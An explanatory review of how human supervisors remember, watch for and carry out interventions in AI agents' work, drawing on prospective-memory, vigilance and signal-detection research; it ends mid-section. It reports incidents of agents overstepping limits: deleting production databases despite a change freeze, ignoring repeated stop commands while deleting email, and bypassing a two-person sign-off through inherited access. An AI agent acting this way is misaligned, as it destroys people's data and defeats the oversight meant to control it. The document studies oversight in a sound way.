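# How reliably human supervisors intervene in the work of AI agents

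## What a supervisor who must intervene later has to do

A person who supervises an AI agent is responsible for what it does while it works and for stepping in when the work goes wrong. Employers rely on this supervision, developers recommend it to their customers, and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, *Keeping an Eye on AI*, 2026). Psychologists have studied much the same job for decades in control rooms, cockpits and cars, because people who mostly watch a machine often fail to step in when they should.

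Suppose a company has an AI agent move its customer records from an old database to a new one, which takes about six hours. The agent copies the tables, tests the copies, fixes any mismatches and, as its last step, deletes the old database. One engineer is responsible for stopping the agent before that deletion so that she can compare the two databases herself. At nine in the morning she knows she has to step in at about three in the afternoon, and she has meetings and other work in between. The task is not difficult, but she may forget it, check the screen too early and not look again, accept the agent's report of a clean test as proof, or press stop after the deletion has run.

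*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes deletions of this kind by agents. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a founder's production database, the live copy that a business runs on, although he had ordered a freeze on all changes. He learned of the deletion only after it was over. In another case, an agent in the code editor Cursor deleted the production database of a firm called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. Anyone who planned to intervene when they saw the deletion begin would have been too late.

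### Agents, supervisors and interventions

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by acting on software, accounts or equipment with some independence. Wang and colleagues use a similar definition and treat independence as a matter of degree, based on how much the agent does between points of human involvement. The company that deploys the agent decides how much that is, so the same model may need permission for every command at one firm and run all night without it at another.

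The supervisor is the person responsible for stepping in when an automated system or AI agent needs correcting or stopping. Gaube and colleagues argue that an organisation has to give this role to particular people, train them and fit them into its structure. With coding agents and consumer agents, the role mostly falls by default to whoever starts the agent. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe a tension in being both user and supervisor, because the user wants the job done but must also judge whether each action towards it is safe.

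A supervisor intervenes when they stop, correct, refuse or take over what the system is doing. Gaube and colleagues also count retraining or redesigning the system, which may prevent the next failure but doesn't help the supervisor deal with the current one.

### How companies arrange the supervision

Under the strictest arrangement, the supervisor approves each step. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long worked this way by default. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Supervisors don't have to remember to step in, because the agent waits for an answer, but they do have to judge each request, dozens or hundreds of times a day. According to Mitchell and colleagues, sound approval would require an expert's assessment of the decision, some foresight about unintended effects, and an understanding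 of the agent's plan, current state and earlier actions. Users seem to give single commands less thought than that. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of its requests to take a particular action. Most of those actions are probably harmless, so the 3% figure doesn't prove that users are careless, but it would be hard to tell from that figure whether they approve requests carefully or out of habit.

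A supervisor can also let the agent run and watch continuously, ready to intervene. This takes sustained attention, and also speed, because the supervisor has to recognise an error while the agent is making it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users often can't keep up with the long, dense stream of an agent's reasoning, tool choices and exchanges with other programs.

More commonly the supervisor does other work until a call comes. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), a framework that grades agents by the role left to the user, describes an agent that calls its user only when it reaches a failure or a high-risk state, or when it needs an approval, possibly under conditions the user set beforehand. The framework calls this user an "approver", which is a little misleading because she is mostly attending to something else. She must be able to drop one task and quickly understand another.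 The system must also be able to detect when to call her. In Claude Code's newer auto mode, a classifier, which is a separate automated check, examines the agent's actions and blocks risky ones. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking the user. If nothing in the system is set up to call the supervisor, she must remember to intervene. The engineer with the database relies entirely on this ability, which psychologists call prospective memory, to carry out an intended action after a delay filled with other activity.

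Finally, the supervisor may review the work afterwards. At the company Nuro, research agents run overnight and submit finished code changes, which people review by morning. The reviewer has to find errors without having seen them being made and can correct only what is still reversible, so this kind of review is no safeguard against an agent deleting the old database.

In practice, supervisors shift between these arrangements. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* summarises a usage study in which experienced users let the agent work on its own for longer, yet interrupted it more often. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews in which one user described giving an agent its instructions, doing something else and coming back to inspect the result. Another described scrolling through YouTube while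 the agent worked. A company's written procedure may well require continuous watching when its staff actually review the work afterwards.

### Kinds of notice

The engineer has specific advance notice, which means someone has told her beforehand which event will require an intervention. A supervisor who has only a general warning knows that the system may fail, but not when or how. A takeover request is a signal from the system, at or shortly before the moment of intervention, for the supervisor to take control. The lead time is the time from that signal until the intervention must have taken effect.

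With specific advance notice, a supervisor knows what to look for and can prepare. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, mentions plant operators who came into the control room a quarter to half an hour before they were due to take over, to get a feel for what the process was doing. The main risk is that the supervisor forgets, since she has to remember at the right time, perhaps without a prompt. With a general warning, she has no particular moment to remember, so she has to work out where to look and keep looking, though most checks will find nothing. If the system sends a takeover request, she doesn't need to remember and has much less to detect. But she has little time to respond, and often doesn't understand the situation well enough because she has been busy with something else.

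For this reason, a result from one kind of notice cannot be assumed to hold for another. A driver's prompt response to an alarm does not show whether he would remember, three hours into a journey and without an alarm, to leave the motorway at a certain exit. Similarly, someone who remembers appointments well may not be good at finding an unannounced fault in a long file.

An experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues shows how much supervisors' performance can vary even within one task. Thirty-six people programmed with a coding agent whose code was sometimes faulty. All of them received a general warning that the automatic checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee that the code met every requirement. When faulty code passed the checks, with nothing else to signal the fault, participants corrected it in 28 of 71 tasks. When the checks failed and a comment pointed to the fault,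 they found it easily. Like a takeover request in a car, a failed check marks the moment to intervene. Unlike drivers, though, the participants could wait until they were satisfied with the code before moving on.

### From remembering to taking effect

Gaube and colleagues describe oversight as a loop in which people monitor a system, assess the risk, decide and intervene. A single intervention is easier to study in smaller pieces, because it can break at any of them:

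1. Remember, or stay attentive. The engineer thinks of the deletion while it is still ahead.
2. Look. She opens the agent's log at the part that matters.
3. Recognise the need. She sees that the deletion comes next.
4. Regain understanding. She works out what the agent has done in six hours, and in what state a stop would leave the records.
5. Decide. She chooses to stop the agent, correct it or let it go on.
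6. Act. She has the authority and a control within reach, and she uses it.
7. Have the act take effect. The agent halts before the old database is gone.

Cases from public incident databases show breaks at several of these points. Wang and colleagues sorted 695 incidents, including 242 in which the agent led the work. In 38 of those 242, an error went unnoticed until it had affected later actions or other people. In 54, the failure was visible but left no real chance to stop it, and in 17, an attempt to stop the agent or hand over control failed. An incident can fall under more than one heading, and the counts reflect what got into public reports, so they don't measure how often each break occurs in use. In one case, a director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent built on the software OpenClaw begin to delete her email. The first six steps went well enough, as she recognised the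 problem at once and sent repeated stop commands from her phone, but the commands had no effect. By the time she had reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 messages were gone. At Amazon, an agent named Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access and so bypassed the two-person sign-off normally required for changes to live systems, which meant that the occasion to look never arose.

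The order of the steps is not rigid. Where a stop costs little, a sensible supervisor stops first and works out what happened afterwards. An approval prompt or a takeover request also does the first step for her. But every step that a given arrangement leaves to the supervisor has to succeed, and early enough for the rest to follow. If E₁ to E₇ stand for success at the seven steps, the probability R that the intervention succeeds is

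R = P(E₁) × P(E₂ | E₁) × P(E₃ | E₁, E₂) × … × P(E₇ | E₁, …, E₆)

where the upright bar means "given that". This is the chain rule of probability, and it holds whether or not the steps influence one another. Since no factor is greater than one, R cannot exceed the smallest of them: a perfect stop button does nothing for an engineer who has forgotten the deletion. The conditions matter just as much. An experimenter who seats people in front of a screen and asks them to find errors measures the third factor, for people who are already looking, and learns nothing about the first. The formula covers one opportunity, so a second look or a second supervisor needs terms of its own. It also takes no account of needless interventions. A supervisor who halted the agent every ten minutes might achieve a high R and get no work out of it.

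### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about industrial processes and drew some of her examples from the flight deck. She argues that designers who regard the human operator as unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator whatever they could not think how to automate. The operator must then monitor whether the automatic system is working correctly and, if it is not, take over or call someone more experienced. Both tasks need abilities that people maintain by running the process themselves, and automation removes that practice.

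A supervisor who has to take over may have lost the skill to do it. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, and the output settles smoothly, while a novice makes it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so an experienced operator may have become a novice again after a long spell of monitoring. Knowledge fades too, because people retrieve best what they use often. Operators also learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and classroom teaching cannot replace that experience. They tend to have to take over when something has already gone wrong, which calls for more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

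Monitoring also takes skill. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) restates Bainbridge's point that monitors without skill would not know what they were looking at or for. Bainbridge added, citing laboratory studies of vigilance, that nobody can keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Her deepest objection is that if a company installs a computer because it decides faster than a person and on more evidence, the person cannot check its decisions one by one as they occur. The person can only judge whether they look acceptable in general. If the company also distrusts human judgement on the matter, it is unclear whether the person's verdict or the computer's should prevail.

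Supervisors may need the most training for systems that rarely need their help, because they no longer get practice from ordinary work. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. She also wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

She built this case from examples and earlier studies and ran no experiment to test it as a whole. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* finds the ironies still present three decades later, but it also relies on published or reported cases, so it is hard to say how widespread they are. The programming experiment of Dissanayake and colleagues offers a first hint for AI agents. Participants who rated themselves advanced in the programming language resolved 57.1% of the hidden faults and beginners 16.7%, while experience with agents made no measurable difference. The groups had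 only seven and six people, and the experiment did not measure loss of skill. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that supervising agents wears down the capacities it requires, but theirs is a position paper.

One part of the problem may be milder for software. Bainbridge distinguishes processes that operators can shut down easily and with little loss from those that somebody has to keep stable, such as an aircraft in flight. A supervisor can usually pause an agent drafting code. An agent halfway through moving a database is more like the aircraft, because stopping it at the wrong point may leave records split between two places.

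### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about supervisors comes from studies of pilots, air traffic controllers and drivers of partly automated cars. Wang and colleagues say the main difficulty in applying this research to agents is that it studied trained operators of machines with fixed functions, while many users of agents have no such training and hand over open-ended tasks in ordinary language. Laboratory conditions also differ from everyday use. In *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* (Somon, Campagne and colleagues, 2022), 18 people judged the manoeuvres of a simulated aircraft while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The simulator chose wrongly in 40% of trials, a rate set high to give enough errors for the analysis, and it froze until the participant answered. People would not keep using an agent that failed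 so often, and few agents stop on their own at each doubtful point.

Direct evidence on agents is recent and scarce. Dissanayake and colleagues tested 36 people on short programming tasks. Anthropic slipped one clearly dangerous command into the approval prompts of each of 1,053 paid testers, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The company published that figure to justify replacing such prompts with its own automatic check, and the testers worked in an environment built for the study, with no project of their own at risk. The figure is therefore better read as a warning about approval prompts than as an estimate of how often an engineer guarding her employer's records would refuse such a command.

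*The Law of Stop* (2026) uses a larger set of cases, coding about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. In a large majority, nothing stopped the system, more often because nobody had the means or legal authority to stop it than because someone failed to act. Few of the incidents involved true agents. A catalogue of harms also includes few cases in which a supervisor prevented the harm, so it can show how interventions fail but not how often they succeed.

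## Remembering an intervention that is due after a delay

The engineer with the database has nothing to prompt her, so she has to remember the deletion in the middle of other work. People often fail at this. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools* (Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues, 2022), a review of how people use reminders, cites diary studies in which 50–70% of everyday memory failures involved forgetting to do something the person had meant to do, rather than forgetting a fact or a name.

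The engineer has to interrupt herself at three o'clock because nobody asks her then whether she has something to do, whereas an exam question prompts the candidate to search her memory. Stone et al. (2001) describe the same demand on an air traffic controller who cannot clear an aircraft for takeoff until others are out of the way. He puts off the clearance, keeps handling other traffic, and then has to break off that work at the right moment to give it.

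### The laboratory task

Most experiments on prospective memory follow a procedure that the psychologists Einstein and McDaniel introduced. Participants first practise an absorbing task. In many versions, they see strings of letters and press one key for a word and another for a non-word. The experimenter then gives them an intention, such as pressing a third key whenever the word "box" appears. After a while on an unrelated task, such as arithmetic problems, they go back to sorting letter strings. If they press the usual key for a word when "box" eventually appears, they have forgotten the intention, and they see nothing on the screen to indicate the mistake. Valdez and Bugg (2026), in *Is Prospective Memory Monitoring Governed by Dual Processes*, explain that the procedure includes these other tasks because people outside the laboratory can rarely just sit and wait for the moment to act.

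Many experimenters also ask participants afterwards what the instruction was. Someone who can repeat it but never pressed the key remembered what they intended to do but forgot to do it. If the engineer failed to act at three, she would probably fail in this way, and at ten past three she could still say exactly what she should have done.

A weakness of this procedure is that participants may keep the instruction in mind throughout. Uttl (2011), in *Transparent Meta-Analysis*, reserves the term "prospective memory proper" for plans that leave consciousness and must later return to it. If the plan stays in consciousness while the person looks out for the cue, he calls the task vigilance, which is closer to continuous watching. The two are hard to tell apart in the laboratory, where delays often last only minutes or seconds, but the engineer will stop thinking about the database during six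 hours of meetings.

### What sets off the intention

McGuire and Gutzwiller (2025), in *The effect of stress on prospective memory in robotic command and control*, distinguish three kinds of intention by what should trigger them. An event-based intention has a cue in the surroundings, as when seeing a colleague reminds someone to give them a message. A time-based intention is due at a certain time or after a certain interval. An activity-based intention is due between two activities, as when someone plans to go to the post office after lunch and before returning to work. McGuire and Gutzwiller expect time-based and activity-based intentions to take more attention because people have to keep track of the clock or of their own progress.

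The engineer can plan to stop the agent when its log shows that the copying is finished, at three o'clock, or after the budget meeting and before she starts on her email. She would be relying on a different cue in each case.

Whether her other work leads her to attend to the cue also matters. Psychologists call a cue focal if the ongoing task already requires the person to process the features that matter for the intention. In an example Uttl repeats from McDaniel and Einstein, a friend for whom one has a message is a focal cue during a conversation with that friend, but a non-focal one when glimpsed across a party while one is talking to someone else. For an engineer who is reading the agent's log line by line, a line about the upcoming deletion is a focal cue. The same line is non-focal if she is writing a report while the log scrolls past on a second monitor, and if the log is closed,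 she has no cue.

### Monitoring and spontaneous retrieval

People can remember an intention by monitoring, which means keeping it in mind and checking their surroundings for the cue to act. They can also forget about it until the cue brings it back to mind, which is called spontaneous retrieval, as when passing a supermarket on the way home reminds someone to shop. According to McDaniel and Einstein's multiprocess theory, people use both processes, depending on the kind of intention and the circumstances.

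Monitoring takes attention away from other work. Valdez and Bugg describe an experiment by Smith in which participants sorted letter strings, half of them while keeping an intention in mind. That half sorted more slowly, and psychologists now treat such slowing as a sign of monitoring. Because monitoring slows other work, people do better to monitor selectively. Someone with a message for a friend who is usually on campus can look out for her there and not at the gym. Similarly, the engineer has little reason to think about the deletion at ten in the morning.

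How people switch monitoring on and off is less clear. Guynn had participants memorise words while tracking an asterisk on a screen. On marked trials, they also had to press a key if the name of a fruit appeared. When marked and unmarked trials alternated, tracking got worse even on the unmarked ones, where fruit names required no key press. Guynn inferred that people stay in a general state of readiness while the cue seems possible, and add specific checks when an item might be the cue. Valdez and Bugg repeated the result with much the same tasks but found little support for it when participants sorted letter strings. The evidence that monitoring impairs performance on another task is therefore stronger than the evidence that monitoring has these two parts.

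Spontaneous retrieval would suit a busy supervisor better, as she could give her full attention to something else. It works best when the cue is striking, closely related to the ongoing work, or in a place where that work directs attention anyway. McDaniel and Einstein have called retrieval from focal cues automatic. Uttl disputes this, arguing that automatic retrieval should hardly decline with age, yet in the studies McDaniel and Einstein had tabulated, older adults did worse than younger ones by 0.55 standard deviations with focal cues and 0.85 with non-focal ones. McGuire and Gutzwiller cite experiments by Harrison and colleagues that are also evidence against a fully automatic process. A moderately hard second task left spontaneous retrieval intact, but having to generate random numbers disrupted it. A supervisor doing demanding work may therefore forget to intervene even when the cue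 is good.

People also stop looking for cues that never come. Moore, Lampinen and colleagues (2022), in *Prior experience with target encounter affects attention allocation and prospective memory performance*, had students judge whether the colour of a word matched one of four coloured rectangles they had just seen. The students also had to press a separate key if they saw any of six memorised target words. The task had four blocks, each with new targets. Of the 183 students analysed, some saw targets in every block, while the others were told to expect them in every block but saw none until the fourth. In that block, the second group spotted 24% of the targets and the first group spotted 46%.

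The students who had met no targets had apparently stopped monitoring for them, which may explain the drop in detection. By the third block, they took about 1.1 seconds for each colour judgement and the others took about 1.4, although the groups had been equally fast before the first target appeared. In a second experiment, with 274 participants who looked for any animal or item of clothing, Moore and colleagues again found the difference in detection but no difference in speed. The drop in detection therefore seems reliable, but reduced monitoring may be only part of the explanation.

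A supervisor could have a similar experience. Suppose the engineer has supervised three earlier migrations, and each time she was told to step in before a deletion, which the team then postponed. On the fourth migration she gets the same instruction but has less reason to expect the deletion to happen. The percentages don't apply to her, because the students had to look for six words in a deliberately awkward task and missed more than half of the targets even when targets had appeared regularly.

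### Deferred tasks in simulated work

Researchers have applied these ideas in simulations of air traffic control, where people often postpone actions. In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, participants managed a sector of airspace and routinely handed aircraft on to the next one. Occasionally they were told to depart from this routine for a later handoff. The delay ranged from 37 to 117 seconds, and participants were less likely to remember the instruction after longer delays. *Applying Psychological Science to Examine Prospective Memory in Simulated Air Traffic Control* reports that people who have to remember a deferred action also perform worse on their ongoing control work.

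A supervisor who approves an agent's requests one after another, but must refuse the one that deletes the old database, faces a similar task. If she forgets, she will approve that request without hesitating, because approval is her routine response.

Interruptions are a further risk. Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2018), in *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*, varied whether an interruption occurred and what kind it was. *Effect of task interruption on the situation awareness of air traffic controllers* summarises this work as showing that people are particularly prone to forgetting an intention because other material interferes with it. The participants were undergraduates with limited training. Wilson told PsyPost, in *Study shows how interruptions could screw up the prospective memory*, that expert controllers would forget far less often, but this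 offers little reassurance when the supervisor is an untrained user.

McGuire and Gutzwiller tested people with more relevant experience. Their participants came from the Naval Postgraduate School, and most were active-duty officers. Each steered a real robot through five rooms using its video feed, stopping in every room to sort 30 identity badges into military and civilian. They also had to remember two intentions. The event-based intention was to press a different key whenever a badge belonged to a medical doctor. The activity-based intention was to say the room number aloud after finishing the badges and before driving on. Half the participants were put under stress by hard or insoluble problems beforehand, a supposed comparison with their peers, and continuous white noise.

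Participants responded to the doctors' badges about 93% of the time, with or without stress. They remembered the room number less often, in 46% of cases under low stress and 74% under high stress. The cues could explain this difference. Participants had to read each badge anyway, so "M.D." was focal and distinctive, while nothing marked the gap between the last badge and the door. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the cues, though, because the two intentions also called for different responses. The scores for room numbers may also be too high, since the researchers excluded 13 people who had failed a check on whether they remembered that instruction at all.

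Participants also differed widely. In both stress groups, the standard deviation for room numbers was 0.42 on a scale from zero to one, where the largest possible standard deviation is about 0.5. Many participants must have remembered nearly every time or almost never. Even if a company knew that its supervisors remember half of such interventions on average, it would know little about how often a particular supervisor remembers.

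This result does not justify putting supervisors under pressure. McGuire and Gutzwiller had expected stress to do harm, and they suggest that it helped by narrowing attention onto the task. They judged the stress from the white noise to be moderate at most, and an emergency in a live database may be far more stressful. The benefit also appeared only when the intentions came in the second half of the session. They analysed 101 people, although their own calculation had called for 152, and they ask for a replication.

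### The runway collision at Los Angeles

Forgetting a deferred action can kill people within minutes. At 6.07 pm on 1 February 1991, a USAir Boeing 737 landed at Los Angeles International Airport on top of a small SkyWest airliner that was waiting on the runway for permission to take off. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Runway Collision of USAir Flight 1493, Boeing 737 and Skywest Flight 5569* (1991), lists 34 deaths: all 12 people on the SkyWest aircraft and 22 on the Boeing. Another passenger died of his burns 31 days after the collision, but the board counted him as seriously injured under federal rules.

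One controller was handling both aircraft. At 18:04:44 she told the SkyWest crew to move onto the runway and hold there while other traffic crossed further down. One of the crossing aircraft had left her radio frequency by mistake, and she called it repeatedly. When it came back, she cleared it to cross. The NTSB took what she said to its crew at 18:05:16 as evidence that she still knew the SkyWest aircraft was on the runway. At 18:05:53, 37 seconds later, she cleared the Boeing to land. About 15 seconds after that, a third commuter aircraft reported that it was ready to go. She didn't have the paper strip with its flight details, so she joined a search for it when she could have been scanning the runway.

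McGuire and Gutzwiller cite the accident as a failure of prospective memory, because the controller forgot to clear one aircraft for takeoff before clearing another to land. The NTSB concluded that she forgot the SkyWest aircraft and also later mistook a plane of the same type, on a taxiway in front of her, for it. She therefore had a plausible but false belief that the runway was empty, which a simple reminder to clear SkyWest for takeoff might not have corrected.

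The runway controller described the traffic as light to moderate, although the NTSB considered her combined duties abnormally burdensome. According to the NTSB, the probable cause was that the tower's managers had not provided the backups national standards required, and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not properly overseen those managers. The standards required the ground controller to mark each flight's strip with its runway. Los Angeles had dropped this step to reduce the ground controller's workload, so the runway controller had to rely on what she could see and remember.

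A ground radar display at the controller's position was out of service that night. The NTSB could not say whether a working display would have prevented the collision, because a controller who had forgotten the aircraft would have had no reason to look at that part of the display. Similarly, a dashboard that shows an agent's progress helps only if the supervisor thinks to look at it.

### Handing the intention to something else

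The strips at Los Angeles would have given the controller a record on her desk of some of what she had to remember. Psychologists use the term intention offloading for creating a cue in the surroundings to prompt a delayed intention, such as setting a calendar alert or leaving a parcel by the front door.

*Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment* (Gilbert, 2014) describes an online task for studying how people remember to act after a delay. Participants dragged ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order, except for one or three special circles that they had to drag to a different side. They could set a reminder by moving a special circle towards its proper side at the start. Some participants also had to answer an arithmetic question partway through. When participants couldn't set reminders, this interruption lowered the share of special circles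 they moved correctly. When they could, interrupted participants set more reminders and did as well as those who weren't interrupted. The delays lasted only seconds, but the result suggests that a reminder can cancel the harm of an interruption.

Gilbert and colleagues report in their review that participants in a harder version of the task typically got 50–60% right from memory and 90–100% with reminders. Uttl's work on ageing suggests that external aids also help outside the laboratory. Older adults do worse than younger ones on laboratory tests of prospective memory, but in daily life they are better at remembering things due at a set time. Uttl attributes this to external aids, motivation and other ways of compensating, though studies of daily life cannot separate their effects.

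People don't always judge well when they need a reminder. Gilbert and colleagues tested this by offering participants more points for each item they remembered unaided than for each one they remembered with a reminder. Let m be the chance of success from memory and r the chance with a reminder, and let the two options pay V and v points. The reminder is the better choice when

r × v > m × V

Suppose someone remembers 55% of the time unaided and always with a reminder. If remembering unaided earns 10 points, she averages 5.5 points per attempt, so she should choose the reminder when remembering with it earns 6. Participants in these studies consistently chose reminders more often than would maximize their points. They also tend to underestimate their prospective memory.

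Supervisors seldom set too many reminders. Suppose a supervisor would remember to intervene with probability m unaided and r with a reminder. If a missed intervention causes a loss L and setting the reminder takes effort c, measured in the same units, the reminder is worth setting when (r − m) × L > c. An engineer who would remember 95% of the time unaided and 99% of the time with an alarm should set the alarm unless the effort exceeds 4% of the loss. If the loss would be a company's customer records, the minute it takes to set the alarm is far below that threshold.

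The greater risk comes from supervisors who feel sure they will remember. Gilbert and colleagues describe an experiment in which people's confidence predicted whether they set reminders, even though it was unrelated to how well they remembered. In the 2014 experiments, most people set reminders either nearly always or hardly ever. If an organisation leaves the choice to each supervisor, some will probably never set a reminder, and they may not be the ones with the best memories. It would be safer to make the reminder part of assigning the job.

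Gilbert and colleagues cite work by Ryder and colleagues suggesting that a reminder of the cue, meaning when to act, may help more than a reminder of the action. "Check the migration" is therefore a poor note, because it doesn't tell the engineer when to check. A better note is "When the log shows that copying is complete, stop the agent before it deletes anything", which includes both the cue and the action.

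A plan in the form "when X happens, I will do Y" is known as an implementation intention. Forming one is useful because it makes the supervisor decide in advance which event should prompt her to act, but she still has to notice that event. The students in the experiment by Moore and colleagues had an instruction in exactly this form and had memorized the target words, yet they missed most of the targets. Such a plan should therefore supplement an external reminder, not replace it.

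### Stopping an agent at a named step or hour

None of these experiments involved an AI agent, so applying them to the engineer is an inference. Her task is easier than the laboratory one in some ways, because she has one important intention, a strong motive and a calendar. But her delay lasts hours, and the laboratory rates cannot be used to estimate how often she would forget. The importance of the cue and the benefit of an external reminder probably do apply to her, since both follow from the difficulty of returning to an intention while busy with something else.

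The engineer can easily set an alarm for a specific time, but the agent doesn't keep to her timetable. If the copying goes quickly and the deletion starts at 2:20, an alarm set for 3:00 will go off too late. She needs an alarm early enough for the fastest plausible run, and when it goes off, she should check how far the agent has got and set the next one accordingly.

A named step follows the agent's actual progress, but it appears only on a screen the supervisor may not be looking at. Someone has to set up a signal that reaches her, such as a phone alert when the last table has been copied. A program that monitors the database or the log should send the alert, because an agent that skips the step or misreads its instructions may also fail to send it. Better still, the company can have the agent wait for her answer before it deletes anything.

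The timing of a reminder should be chosen as carefully as its wording. If the supervisor is reminded at nine of something due at three, the reminder mostly repeats what she already knows, and she still has six hours to forget it. An alert a few minutes before the agent could first delete anything leaves her little time to forget, but she may need longer than that to understand what the agent has done. Two alerts solve this, one when she should start reading the log and one when she should act.

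Even a well-timed alert can come during a meeting. If the supervisor silences it and plans to look when the meeting ends, she has to remember to do so without a reminder. In the simulated control room, people became more likely to forget within two minutes. She should either open the log at once or set the alarm again before she puts the phone down.

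## Staying attentive during long monitoring

The engineer could watch the agent for all six hours so that she doesn't have to remember the deletion, but she would then have to notice one important line among thousands that require no action. Psychologists call this kind of watching vigilance. People tend to get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch, a decline known as the vigilance decrement.

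### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its radar operators were missing German submarines. He built a laboratory version of their job, in which observers spent two hours watching a line move in regular steps like a clock hand and reported the rare occasions when it made a double jump. Detection dropped steeply in the first half-hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not keep up their attention for that long without making mistakes.

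Mackworth also looked for ways to prevent the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it, but that urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. A company that responds to a missed error by telling its supervisors to concentrate harder may therefore see no improvement.

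Attention can decline well before half an hour. *Beyond detection rate* (Skinner and Giesbrecht, 2025) describes a task in which people watch a stream of images and respond to the few that stay on the screen for 1,120 milliseconds instead of the usual 800. Detection falls within three minutes. Hemmerich and colleagues point out that the smooth curve of declining detection over time is mostly a feature of group averages and rarely fits individuals well, so a company cannot use it to predict the minute when a particular supervisor will become unreliable.

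### Sensitivity and criterion

A supervisor may miss more errors because she has become less able to tell them from harmless events, or because she has become more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these causes. It assumes that every event gives her some evidence that it is an error. The evidence varies at random, so a harmless event sometimes looks suspicious and an error sometimes looks harmless. She reports an event when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the criterion. Her sensitivity is the difference between the average evidence from errors and the average evidence from harmless events, measured in standard deviations.

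Researchers estimate both from the hit rate H, the share of signals she reports, and the false-alarm rate F, the share of harmless events she reports:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here d′ is sensitivity and c is the criterion. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.9) is about 1.28. The formulas assume the evidence is normally distributed, with the same spread for signals and harmless events. A positive c means the watcher leans towards not reporting.

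In an invented example, a supervisor stops the agent at 90% of its dangerous actions and 5% of its harmless ones during her first hour. By the fourth hour, these rates have fallen to 75% and 2%. Her sensitivity (d′) has dropped only from about 2.93 to 2.73, but her criterion (c) has risen from about 0.18 to 0.69. She can still tell the two kinds of action apart nearly as well, but she requires much stronger evidence before she intervenes. If her sensitivity had not changed, the stricter criterion would still have lowered her hit rate from 90% to 78%.

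For this supervisor, the remedy is to make her more willing to stop the agent. Let p be the share of actions that are dangerous, M the cost of missing one and N the cost of a needless stop. The criterion with the lowest expected cost is

c = (1/d′) × ln[((1 − p)/p) × (N/M)]

If one action in a hundred is dangerous and both mistakes are equally harmful, the best c at a d′ of 2.93 is about 1.57, so the supervisor would be right to be very reluctant to stop an action. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a needless stop, the best c is zero. The company can tell her how much harm a miss would do, and it can make stopping less disruptive, for instance with a pause that loses no work. Neither measure would restore lost sensitivity. A supervisor who can no longer tell dangerous actions from harmless ones would catch more of the dangerous ones only by stopping more of the harmless ones too. She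 needs a clearer display, a rest or someone to take over.

Signal detection theory assumes that the watcher is paying attention to the display. Jerison and Pickett pointed out in 1963 that she may have stopped doing so altogether. While she looks away or daydreams, she reports nothing, so hits and false alarms both fall. Klein and Feltmate note that it is hard to use the theory's formulas to distinguish such lapses from a stricter criterion combined with lower sensitivity.

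### Which tasks produce the decrement

In the 1970s Raja Parasuraman compared published experiments to find out when sensitivity itself declines. He concluded that this happens only when events come quickly and the watcher must compare each one with a standard held in memory. He then tested the idea with two listening tasks. In one, every event was a burst of noise and the signal was a tone within it, so listeners could judge each sound on its own. In the other, every event was a tone and the signal was a slightly louder tone, so they had to remember how loud the ordinary one was. The sounds came 15 or 30 times a minute. Over 45 minutes, hits and false alarms fell in both tasks at both rates, but sensitivity fell only in the memory task at the faster rate.

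A later meta-analysis by See and colleagues found the loss of sensitivity to be more widespread. It combined 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity was lower at the end of the watch in the vast majority. The average loss was 0.71 on a scale that divides the loss by the random variation in the data. Fast sensory tasks that required memory averaged 0.72, in line with Parasuraman's rule. But slow sensory tasks that required no memory averaged 0.91, although only seven conditions tested this kind of task.

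Many of these measurements have a weakness because people on watch raise very few false alarms. Someone who raises none at the start cannot raise fewer later, so if she becomes more cautious, only her hits fall, which makes it look as if she has lost sensitivity. Thomson and colleagues demonstrated this with a task in which people picked out the names of four-legged animals. For one group, the other words included some animals without four legs, which were easy to mistake for targets. Sensitivity fell over time when it was calculated over all the words, but held steady when it was calculated over only the targets and these similar words, although the criterion still became stricter.

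In their review of this work, Klein and Feltmate accept that some reported losses of sensitivity are artefacts, but think dismissing them all is unwarranted. Newer analyses estimate lapses separately. Hemmerich and colleagues report that one found lower sensitivity, a stricter criterion and more lapses, but that later studies using the same method confirmed only the stricter criterion and the lapses. A supervisor who misses an error late in her watch is therefore more likely to have become reluctant to act, or to have stopped looking, than to have lost the ability to recognise it.

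### When signals are rare

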